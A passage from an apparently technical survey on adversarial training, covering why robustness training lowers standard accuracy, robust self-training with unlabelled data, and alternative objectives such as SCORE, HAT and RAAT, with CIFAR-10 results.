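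Extra data can therefore do large harm only if the true parameters θ\* have a much larger norm than the parameters that standard training finds. This is consistent with the simulations, in which adversarial training did harm when the true function was a sloping staircase but helped when it was flat. A large norm is not sufficient, however, because extra data do no harm when the variances are equal, whatever the norm of θ\*.

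### Why local corrections disturb a spline's global shape

The same theorem applies to the staircase. A cubic spline is a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, so fitting one is linear regression with the heights of the bumps at x as the inputs. The penalty on bending is a quadratic function of the weights, and a change of coordinates turns it into the squared length ‖θ‖². (Straight lines do not bend at all, so strictly this requires a tiny extra penalty on them.)

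In the new coordinates, the eigenvectors of Σ look like waves along the staircase. Slow waves, which describe the global shape of the curve, have large eigenvalues, while fast waves, which describe local detail such as the steps, have small ones. An error in the global shape therefore raises the test error much more than an error of the same size in the local detail.

Raghunathan and colleagues examined one slow wave and the fastest wave in a case with training points at 0 and 1. The standard solution is a straight line, and the part it lacks is mostly the fast wave. A point right next to a training point has components along both waves. When the learner fits this point, the preference for small length spreads the correction over both waves, which introduces an error in the slow one. In the three-coordinate example, the second coordinate corresponds to the fast wave and the third to the slow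 one.

A point farther from the training data is almost entirely aligned with the slow wave. The straight line already fits that component correctly, so fitting such a point barely changes the line. This explains why new anchors left the line unchanged in the earlier experiments, while correctly labelled neighbours sent it in the wrong direction.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem concerns extra points chosen in advance, whereas adversarial training searches for new perturbations as the model changes. In this linear model, adversarial training still reaches the augmented solution if it starts from θ = 0 and ends with an exact fit to every allowed perturbation. Each gradient descent update adds a multiple of some perturbed training input to θ, so the result is the shortest vector that fits every allowed perturbation, regardless of the order in which the adversary found them.

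The choice of perturbation set matters more. An ordinary ℓ2 adversary can also perturb inputs in directions that change the correct output, and training then shrinks θ instead of fitting every perturbed copy, as in the regression problem of Javanmard and colleagues. If the adversary can instead use exactly the directions that preserve the label, a model that ignores all of them must be a multiple of θ\*, and one example with a nonzero label fixes its length. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, note that such training recovers the true parameters. The harm can arise only when the perturbations cover some, but not all, of the label-preserving directions.

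It is hard to say where image perturbations fall. The formula also holds if x stands for features that a fixed function computes from the image, and small pixel changes may well cover only some directions in that feature space. But the theorem does not cover deep networks, because they learn their features during training and adversarial training changes which features they learn.

Label noise can increase the harm. Suppose the training label in the example is 1 + e, where e has mean zero and variance s². The perturbed copy has the same noisy label, so the augmented solution becomes (1 + e) times (1, −½, −½). The harm grows from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2.5s² because the noise also affects the second and third parameters. In other problems, fitting perturbed copies reduces the effect of noise, as it did on the flat staircase.

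The effect does not depend on measuring length by the ℓ2 norm. Raghunathan and colleagues also constructed an example for learners that minimize the ℓ1 norm, which favours solutions with many zeros. With one convenient choice of numbers, the three possible inputs are

a = (1.5, 1, 0), b = (0, 1, 1.5) and c = (1.5, 0, 1)

The true parameters are (1, 1, 1), so the output is always 2.5. The adversary may exchange a and b. If the sample contains only a, standard training returns (1.67, 0, 0), which predicts a and c correctly but predicts 0 for b. Adversarial training has to fit both a and b, and returns (0, 2.5, 0), which predicts 0 for c. If 90% of inputs are a, 1% are b and 9% are c, adding b to the training data multiplies the error on unperturbed data by nine. The example is less relevant to imperceptible attacks, because exchanging a and b changes the input substantially.

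As in the staircase problem, the harm disappears with enough data. Once the training inputs span the whole space, both solutions equal θ\*, so correct extra points change nothing. The model also requires an exact numerical fit, while a classifier only has to put each input on the right side of a boundary. Later work has examined how a preference for small norms affects classification and whether it suits robustness.

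### Exact fits can be fragile without noise

Donhauser and colleagues studied regression with normally distributed inputs whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1. For such inputs, Corollary 1 guarantees that correct extra data never raise the standard error. They trained without perturbations and measured the robust error against label-preserving ℓ2 perturbations. They compared the minimum-norm exact fit with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖₂² to the average squared error and therefore does not fit the data exactly.

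Their formula holds when the numbers of examples and coordinates are both large. With four coordinates per example, ‖θ\*‖ = 1 and ε = 0.4, it gives:

| | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest exact fit | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Predicting 0 for every input | 1 | 1 |

The shortest exact fit has the lowest standard error of the three but the highest robust error, even though the labels contain no noise.

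The error in θ has a part along θ\* and a part perpendicular to it. The standard error weights the two parts equally, but the robust error gives more weight to the perpendicular part because a label-preserving attack works only through that part. In this example, ridge regression reduces the squared length of the perpendicular part from 0.19 to 0.05, while the squared error along θ\* grows from 0.56 to 0.77. Preferring exact fits with the smallest norm therefore suits the standard error here but not the robust error.

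Exact fitting alone is not the problem, because the true parameters also fit the training data exactly and have zero robust error. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) makes the related point that results about particular interpolating methods do not rule out more robust ones.

In classification, Donhauser and colleagues did use adversarial training. They trained a logistic regression with a ridge penalty on 1,000 examples, each with 8,000 coordinates. The label was the sign of the first coordinate, and the adversary could move every coordinate by 0.1. Weakening the penalty beyond the point where robust training accuracy reached 100% substantially raised both the standard and the robust test error. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect.

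These perturbations changed the correct label for about 8% of the examples, which could have acted like label noise. But the test error also rose when they allowed only label-preserving perturbations. To explain this, they conjecture that with a weak penalty the classifier has to achieve a large margin on every training example. In high dimensions the examples are almost perpendicular, so this spreads weight over many irrelevant coordinates. A stronger penalty favours a large average margin, which the classifier can achieve with fewer coordinates.

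They even found that giving some training examples wrong labels could lower the robust error, because it made an exact fit impossible, though a well-chosen ridge penalty worked better. These comparisons are between adversarially trained classifiers, so they do not measure the loss relative to standard training. They suggest that some of the standard error after adversarial training comes from fitting the perturbed examples too closely, which early stopping or regularization could avoid.

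### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, found a more extreme case, in which standard accuracy drops so much that robust accuracy falls too. In one setting, the first coordinate of each input is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, the remaining 999 coordinates are pure noise with variance 1, and there are only 50 training examples. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than 6, so it weakens the signal without changing the correct label. They call this a directed attack.

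The learner is a maximum-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to it when the classes are separable. With so many noise coordinates, there is always a direction in which pure noise separates the 50 examples. The classifier combines this direction with the true signal, in proportion to how far each separates the classes:

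weight on the signal : weight on the noise direction = 6 − ε : g

where ε is the perturbation size in training and g, the margin that noise alone provides, is about 4.35 here. Adversarial training moves every example closer to the true boundary. The signal then looks weaker, and the classifier relies more on noise.

The resulting accuracy against an attack of size ε′ is Φ((6 − ε)(6 − ε′)/g), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Setting ε′ to zero gives the standard accuracy. For ε′ = 4, the errors are approximately:

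| Perturbation size in training | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | below 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 8% | 32% |

Training against the same attack used in the test raises the robust error about sixtyfold. The classifier responds less to changes in the signal only because it uses the signal less, so it makes more mistakes. The robust error rises with ε whenever there are fewer examples than noise coordinates (Theorem 3.1). As in the regression example, a perfectly accurate and robust solution fits the training data, but training selects a different one.

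Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in image networks. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto new backgrounds and let the adversary darken, brighten or blur only the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with small training sets and lowered it with larger ones. Early stopping reduced the difference from standard training but did not remove it. With 20 training images and changes in lighting, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training, both with early stopping. Results were similar on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the adversary could black out a two-by-two-pixel square. Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised the robust error in that experiment.

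A linear classifier for hand gestures gave more direct evidence of the mechanism. After adversarial training with black squares, it put visibly more weight on the image background and less on the hand.

Adversarial training against ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, by contrast, raised the standard error on the bird images but lowered the robust error, even with few examples. The fall in robust accuracy therefore seems specific to attacks that concentrate on the object, and does not occur for the perturbations behind the usual loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

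## Robust self-training: using unlabelled data to remove the loss

In the regression example with three coordinates, adding a correctly labelled perturbed copy raised the standard error because the learner did not account for how much each coordinate varies. Unlabelled inputs contain this information and are usually much cheaper than labelled ones. Robust self-training adds them to adversarial training. Several groups proposed it in 2019 to raise robust accuracy, and in 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it never raises the standard error in linear regression without noise.

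### Two steps and four losses

The first step trains a model in the standard way on the labelled examples. This model then assigns labels to the unlabelled inputs, which researchers call pseudo-labels. The second step trains a new model on both sets by minimizing the sum of four losses, with weights α, β, γ and λ:

| | Unperturbed inputs | Worst perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | α × loss against the true label | β × largest loss against the true label |
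| Unlabelled inputs | γ × loss against the pseudo-label | λ × largest loss against the pseudo-label |

If β and λ are zero, this is ordinary self-training, a much older method. If only β is above zero, it is adversarial training. An adversarially trained model could also supply the pseudo-labels, but it would make more mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

### Why robustness needs few labels

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses the TRADES loss in the second step. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proposes a nearly equivalent method based on ordinary adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) updates the pseudo-labels at every training step, using the current model's predictions. *Robustness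 to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) replaces the pseudo-labels with soft labels, which spread their weight over several classes.

The common idea follows from the identity behind TRADES. The robust error exceeds the standard error only where a perturbation changes the model's prediction, and checking for such changes requires no labels.

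In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem with a million coordinates, one labelled example gave 99.99% standard accuracy, but high robust accuracy took about 20 examples. Self-training makes the other labels unnecessary. The classifier learned from one example will almost certainly label 20 further inputs correctly, and averaging those inputs using the predicted labels gives the same result as averaging 20 labelled examples. Uesato and colleagues proved that one label and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. This matches the number of labelled examples needed without self-training, up to a constant factor.

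The first classifier can be much less accurate than this, and Carmon and colleagues allow it to mislabel a third of the inputs. The wrong pseudo-labels then cancel some of the right ones, which shrinks the signal in the average to a third. The learner therefore needs about nine times as many inputs. Irrelevant inputs also weaken the signal, so if half the unlabelled inputs belong to neither class, the learner needs about four times as many in total.

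These theorems concern only robust accuracy, since standard accuracy never falls in this Gaussian problem. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same argument to motivate a training method that replaces unlabelled images with altered copies of labelled images. The theorem does not cover such copies because it assumes the unlabelled inputs are new, independent draws from the distribution.

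Experiments confirmed that wrong pseudo-labels do little harm to robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 16,000 pseudo-labelled images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. In standard training with pseudo-labels, accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels.

On the house-number dataset SVHN, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images without their labels to 73,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 rose from 75.3% to 86.0%, and standard accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1%. Using the true labels of the extra images raised both accuracies by only 0.4 points more.

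### Completing the staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues first applied the method to the loss of standard accuracy in 2019, on their staircase problem. In the worked example, standard training on anchors 0 to 4 produced the line y = x, which is also correct at anchors 5 to 9. The line can therefore label those anchors correctly when they appear among the unlabelled inputs. Adversarial training then fits a level step at each of them, instead of continuing almost flat beyond anchor 4. Some pseudo-labels are slightly wrong, such as 6.1 instead of 6 for the input 6.1, but such inputs are rare.

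In their simulations, adding 1,000 unlabelled inputs removed most of the gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training. Robust error was also lower than with either method on the labelled examples alone.

### A guarantee for linear regression

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper concerns linear regression without noise. The four losses take a simpler form there. The new model must fit the labelled examples exactly, and no allowed perturbation of any input may change its prediction. Among all parameter vectors θ that satisfy these conditions, robust self-training picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the pseudo-labels. With unlimited unlabelled data, it minimizes

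(θ − s)ᵀ Σ (θ − s)

where s is the standard solution and Σ is again the average of xxᵀ. This expression is a squared distance weighted by Σ. The squared distance from s to the true parameters θ\* is the standard error of s.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove the theorem with algebra, but a geometric argument is shorter:

1. The true parameters satisfy every condition. They fit the labelled data because there is no noise, and label-preserving perturbations do not change their predictions.
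2. The conditions are linear equations, so the permitted vectors form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and θ\* lies in it.
3. Robust self-training returns the point r of this set that is nearest to s.
4. The direction from s to r is perpendicular to the set, in the geometry defined by Σ. Otherwise, a small step within the set would lead to a point nearer to s.
5. The points s, r and θ\* therefore form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

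standard error of s = squared distance from s to r + standard error of r

The standard error of r equals that of s minus the squared distance between r and s, so it can't be higher than that of s. Perturbations change neither the predictions of r nor the correct outputs, so the robust error of r equals its standard error.

In the three-coordinate example, where the second and third coordinates have variances 1 and 9, robust self-training returns (1, −0.9, −0.1). Weighting each squared parameter by its coordinate's variance gave the same solution.

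| | Parameters | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Augmented solution | (1, −½, −½) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (1, −0.9, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The squared distance from s to the new solution is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, which is the reduction in standard error. The augmented solution is also the permitted vector nearest to s, but when distance is measured in the ordinary way.

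The theorem holds for any s that fits the labelled data exactly, so a better standard method gives a stronger guarantee. In practice, the learner can search in each round for the perturbation that changes the current model's prediction most, then refit the model so that this perturbation no longer changes the prediction. This avoids listing every perturbation. Each round adds a new direction, so there are at most d rounds.

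### Noise and limited unlabelled data

The guarantee relies on θ\* satisfying the conditions, which it always does when the labels have no noise. If they are noisy, fitting the labelled data exactly can exclude θ\*, and the guarantee then fails. Suppose the label in the example is again 1 + e, with noise e of variance s². Robust self-training then returns (1 + e) times (1, −0.9, −0.1). Apart from an error in the first parameter that both methods share, its expected standard error is 0.1 + 0.9s², compared with 1 for standard training. Robust self-training is therefore worse than standard training once s² exceeds 1, when the noise is typically as large as the noiseless label.

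The theorem also assumes that the learner knows Σ exactly, which would take unlimited unlabelled data. A rough estimate is enough in the example. If the learner knows that the coordinates are uncorrelated and estimates only their variances, robust self-training beats standard training whenever the estimated variance of the third coordinate is more than about 2.2 times that of the second (the true ratio is 9).

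Another assumption is that the model's predictions stay the same under perturbations of all inputs that can occur, not just the training inputs. If the learner enforces this for only some perturbations, θ\* is still a permitted vector, so the standard error still can't rise, but the robust error may be higher than the standard error.

Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, analyses a similar two-step method with noisy labels. It uses the adversary from Javanmard and colleagues' regression problem, who can change the correct output. All coordinates have the same variance, and the second step trains on unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs but not the original examples. This second step returns a shrunken copy of the first model. Shrinking can raise the standard error, so no result like Theorem 2 holds here.

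Xing's results are about robust error, and they show that the most accurate first model does not always produce the best pseudo-labels for robustness. In a simulation with 50 labelled examples and 200 coordinates, the first model had its lowest standard error with a ridge penalty close to zero, but its pseudo-labels worked best with a penalty of about 1 for ε = 0.3 and about 3 for ε = 0.5.

Earlier work by Xing and colleagues suggests why adversarial training benefits more from unlabelled data than standard training does. In their setting, the best standard model depends only on how outputs relate to inputs, while the best robust model also depends on how the inputs are distributed.

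### CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images

For CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most images in the collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognize these classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near-duplicates of test images and kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each class, though many of the images selected as frogs or deer still showed something else.

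All the networks in the comparison have the same architecture, and robust accuracy refers to ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
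| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With adversarial training in the second step, robust self-training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. With TRADES, the gains were 5.7 and 7.7 points.

Some of the gain in standard accuracy may come from training on unperturbed images rather than from the unlabelled data. The self-trained network gave unperturbed images half the weight, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network, which supplies the figures for adversarial training, trained only on perturbed ones. Mixing the two kinds of image also raised standard accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment, but it lowered robust accuracy, so mixing alone can't explain why both accuracies rose here.

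Robust consistency training tests whether the pseudo-labels matter. It requires the network to give the same prediction for an unlabelled image and its perturbed versions, but does not compare that prediction with a pseudo-label. Robust accuracy was slightly higher than with TRADES alone, but standard accuracy fell to 83.2%. The regression theory predicts such a loss, because without the pseudo-labels the learner still has to ignore the perturbations, but nothing keeps its other predictions close to those of the standard model. In the three-coordinate example, a preference for short vectors would then give the augmented solution again, which has a standard error of 2.5.

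### Weaker attacks, rotations and translations

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a smaller network against weaker attacks. In this experiment, adversarial training and robust self-training both gave equal weight to perturbed and unperturbed images, so the comparison is cleaner.

| Training method | Standard accuracy, ε = 1/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 |
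|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 94.15% | 85.59% | 92.69% | 77.87% |
| Robust self-training | 95.58% | 88.74% | 95.15% | 83.50% |

Standard training of this network gave 94.63% accuracy, so robust self-training more than made up for the loss. It also had a lower error on unperturbed images than standard training with as few as a tenth of the labelled images. Its improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large with few labels as with many, which fits the idea that the loss of accuracy comes from a limited sample.

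By contrast, robust training against rotations and translations does not lower standard accuracy. The adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width or height. Robust training used either the worst of ten random transformations of each image or a single random one.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
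| Worst of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| One random transformation | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Robust self-training, worst of ten | 95.8% | 75.1% |
| Robust self-training, one random transformation | 95.8% | 70.9% |

Robust self-training raised both accuracies further, even though it pulls the new model towards the standard one and so might have cancelled the small benefit of robust training.

### The gap that remains

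In both experiments with the smaller network, standard training had no access to the unlabelled images, so part of the advantage of robust self-training may come from having more data. With the larger network, standard self-training on the same images raised standard accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%. A similar gain for the smaller network would put standard self-training ahead of robust self-training, at least for ε = 2/255.

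When both methods use unlabelled images, the larger network reaches 96.4% with standard training and 91.8% with robust self-training at ε = 8/255, a gap of 4.6 points. Without unlabelled images the gap was 7.9 points, so the images removed about two fifths of the loss. They helped adversarial training much more than standard training, as one would expect if adversarial training suffers more from a shortage of data.

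The same pattern could also arise if the data distribution made some loss of accuracy unavoidable. With too little data, adversarial training may fall short of the best possible combination of standard and robust accuracy, and more data can then improve both until training reaches that limit. The remaining 4.6 points could reflect such a limit, or the unlabelled images may have been too few or too different from CIFAR-10. Wrong pseudo-labels are a less likely cause, since standard self-training also used them and did well.

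The choice of images matters. When Uesato and colleagues expanded their own Tiny Images selection from 200,000 to 500,000 images, standard accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3% and robust accuracy from 62.2% to 58.0%. They attribute the drop to a larger share of images from outside the CIFAR-10 classes. The success of robust self-training is therefore only indirect evidence that limited data causes the loss, and Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would eliminate the loss.

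## Whether the training objective itself causes the loss

Robust self-training adds data but still requires a network to give the same answer for all inputs within each perturbation set. Several groups attribute the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images to this requirement, or to the way adversarial training enforces it. If they are right, a better objective should recover that accuracy without extra data or a loss of robustness.

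### Flattened label probabilities

Image classifiers output a probability for each class. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that adversarial training teaches them the wrong probabilities. Write p(x) for the true label probabilities at an input x and q(x) for the network's output. With unlimited data, standard training minimizes the average of

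D( p(x), q(x) )

and adversarial training minimizes the average of

max over x′ in B(x) of D( p(x), q(x′) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Standard training reaches its optimum when q equals p. Adversarial training compares the output at x′ with the true probabilities at x, so it favours outputs that stay constant across the perturbation set, even where the true probabilities vary.

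Suppose there are two equally common inputs, a and b, and the adversary can turn either into the other. The label is +1 with probability 0.9 at a and 0.7 at b. Adversarial training then gives both inputs a probability of 0.8. The true probabilities have a higher adversarial loss than this compromise, which Pang and colleagues consider a paradox. They propose a "self-consistent robust error", SCORE, that compares the output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

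max over x′ in B(x) of D( p(x′), q(x′) )

This is zero when q equals p, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one.

Nobody can minimize SCORE directly on photographs, because that would require knowing how the true probabilities change around each image. Pang and colleagues therefore bound it. If D is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not, then

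|adversarial loss − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ adversarial loss + C

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) within the perturbation set. With the difference in the probability of +1 as the distance, C is 0.2 in the example. The true probabilities have an adversarial loss of 0.2 and a SCORE of 0, while the constant output of 0.8 has 0.1 for both. Pushing the adversarial loss below C thus moves the network away from the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed late in adversarial training. In a one-dimensional problem where they could calculate C, SCORE began to rise at about the point where the adversarial loss fell below it.

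But flattened probabilities need not change any predicted labels. In the example, the network still correctly predicts +1 for both inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues' result for classification covers this case: with unlimited data, the robust objective does not lower standard accuracy as long as no perturbation changes which label is most probable. Pang and colleagues make the same assumption about labels when they test their networks. Under that assumption, flattening can lower standard accuracy only indirectly, for instance because data or network capacity is limited. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of data can cause a trade-off even under their definition.

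### Results with a squared-error loss

In practice, Pang and colleagues kept the usual adversarial objective and replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the network's probabilities and the label. They made the same change in TRADES. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone:

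| Method | Loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

In tests with a larger network and a million artificially generated training images, switching to squared error and reducing the weight on the robustness term of TRADES raised standard accuracy from 85.97% to 88.61% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.04%. Much of the gain in standard accuracy depended on the smaller weight. With twice that weight, the squared-error network had a standard accuracy of only 86.64%.

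These results are weak evidence for the explanation. The squared-error loss still compares the output at x′ with the label of x, so it rewards constant outputs. It also gives less weight than the KL divergence to examples that the network gets badly wrong, which could help for unrelated reasons. The distances that the theorem covers directly worked poorly. With the ℓ1 distance, standard accuracy reached at most 70%.

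### A new definition or both original goals

SCORE would remove the conflict in both Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating labels on a line and Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because it would count the Bayes classifier as perfectly robust even though the adversary can still reverse nearly all its answers. This makes sense if the perturbation changes the correct answer, but if a person would still give the original label, SCORE's definition of robustness does not count the failure that adversarial training is supposed to prevent.

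A definition of robustness can also be too lenient. Zhang and Sun discuss one that requires only consistent predictions, whether or not they match the true labels. Under this definition, a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust, even if it is right for only one input in ten.

A new objective therefore achieves both original goals only if it raises standard accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, as usually defined, at the same ε. Pang and colleagues' experiments meet this condition, since they changed the training loss but kept the usual test.

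### Margins wider than the perturbation

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to this. If perturbations are limited to size ε, a decision boundary 1.1ε from a training image protects it as well as one 3ε away, but the farther boundary may leave more images of the neighbouring class on the wrong side.

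Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it as TRADES with an extra term. For each image x, the method finds an adversarial perturbation δ and doubles it to make the helper example x + 2δ. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper's label is the class that a normally trained network assigns to x + δ, which is typically wrong. The network's prediction should therefore stay the same up to x + δ and change before x + 2δ.

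Reports of how well this works differ. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a standard accuracy of 84.90% and a robust accuracy of 49.08% for a ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues' TRADES network of the same type had 81.47% and 49.14%, which suggests that HAT gains over three points of standard accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy, although the training set-ups were not identical. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the same paper lists 86.12% and 51.75% for HAT. But HAT has no advantage over TRADES on this architecture in the figures from Levi and Kontorovich's *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023), which are 84.86% and 48.85% for HAT and 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES.

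HAT may also make the network more vulnerable to perturbations slightly larger than ε, which the usual test does not measure. At ε = 8/255, a helper differs from the original by at most 16/255 per colour value, so a person would normally still recognize the object, but the network learns a wrong label for it.

### One perturbation size for every image

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A smaller ε may still be large enough to change what some images show. Tramèr and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020 with invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the correct label changes but the classifier's output stays the same. Training a network to keep the same output under every perturbation of size ε makes such mistakes more likely.

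These mistakes occur on altered inputs, so they do not by themselves imply lower accuracy on ordinary test images. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured also provide no evidence that ε = 8/255 is large enough to turn one CIFAR-10 image into another of a different class. Ambiguous images could still exist outside the dataset.

One response is to choose a different ε for each image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets it according to the image's distance from the network's decision boundary. Wang and colleagues, who proposed *Robust Alignment* in 2026, compared this method with ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10. MMA training had a standard accuracy of 85.5% and a robust accuracy of 37.2%, against 83.5% and 49.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Its standard accuracy was therefore two points higher, but its robust accuracy was almost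 13 points lower. Distance to the network's boundary is also a poor guide to how far an image can be perturbed before its meaning changes, because the boundary may be in the wrong place.

Wang and colleagues tested which training images need the full perturbation. They picked out images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255 or zero hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved standard accuracy. The same reduction for the remaining images made the network much less robust. Full-strength perturbations of images near the decision boundary therefore seem to lower accuracy somewhat while adding almost no robustness.

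### Hard training examples

Images near the boundary are also hard to learn, and adversarial training makes them harder. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this for a logistic model in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. An example affects the weights roughly in proportion to the probability the model gives the wrong class. This probability is 27% for a hard example with a margin of 1 and 2% for an easy one with a margin of 4. An attack that lowers both margins by 1 raises the probabilities to 50% and 5%, so the hard example gains far more influence.

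On CIFAR-10, networks could fit hard examples robustly only by memorizing them. An adversarially trained network correctly classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest training images under attack if it had trained on them, and 0% if it had not. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on just 10,000 images, either the hardest or the easiest. Standard training gave similar standard accuracy with the hardest (77.6%) and the easiest (78.5%), but adversarial training gave only 19.9% with the hardest, compared with 61.6% with the easiest.

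It would be natural to conclude that hard examples cause the loss of standard accuracy. But removing them from the full training set made it worse:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on hard examples raises an adversarially trained network's accuracy on unperturbed images but lowers its accuracy under attack. Lee and colleagues explain this by modifying the data distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues so that hard examples lack the robust feature and the network learns them from non-robust ones. On this account, the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the data at least as much as from the training objective.

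Lee and colleagues smoothed the labels of hard examples instead of removing the examples. Label smoothing trains the network toward, say, 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%, and their method smooths more the harder the example is. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% but left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%, so it did not recover the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training.

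### Recent methods under equal conditions

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training makes a network's internal response to perturbations too constant. They compared the class scores an adversarially trained network gave to test images before and after an attack. The scores changed less on average when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They infer that the network has learned the successfully attacked images too thoroughly, so that it ignores information in the perturbation that could have helped to place the decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that when an image's two highest scores are nearly equal, a small change is enough to reverse their order, so successful attacks should often involve small changes.

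The RPAT method adds a term that encourages the scores to change steadily along the path from the original image to the attacked one. With the default setting, the change over the first half of the path should equal the change over the second half. The network can therefore respond to the perturbation, as long as its prediction stays the same.

RAAT, a method by Wang and colleagues, has a similar aim. It reduces the perturbation for images near the boundary and adds a consistency term. To compute the term, RAAT attacks two augmented copies of an image and blends the results. The term penalizes differences between the network's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies.

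Both papers use the same ResNet-18 baselines, which makes the methods easy to compare. Each entry gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 46.32 / 17.07 |
| With RPAT | 83.20 / 48.00 | 58.22 / 24.88 | 47.68 / 17.77 |
| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 46.77 / 17.88 |

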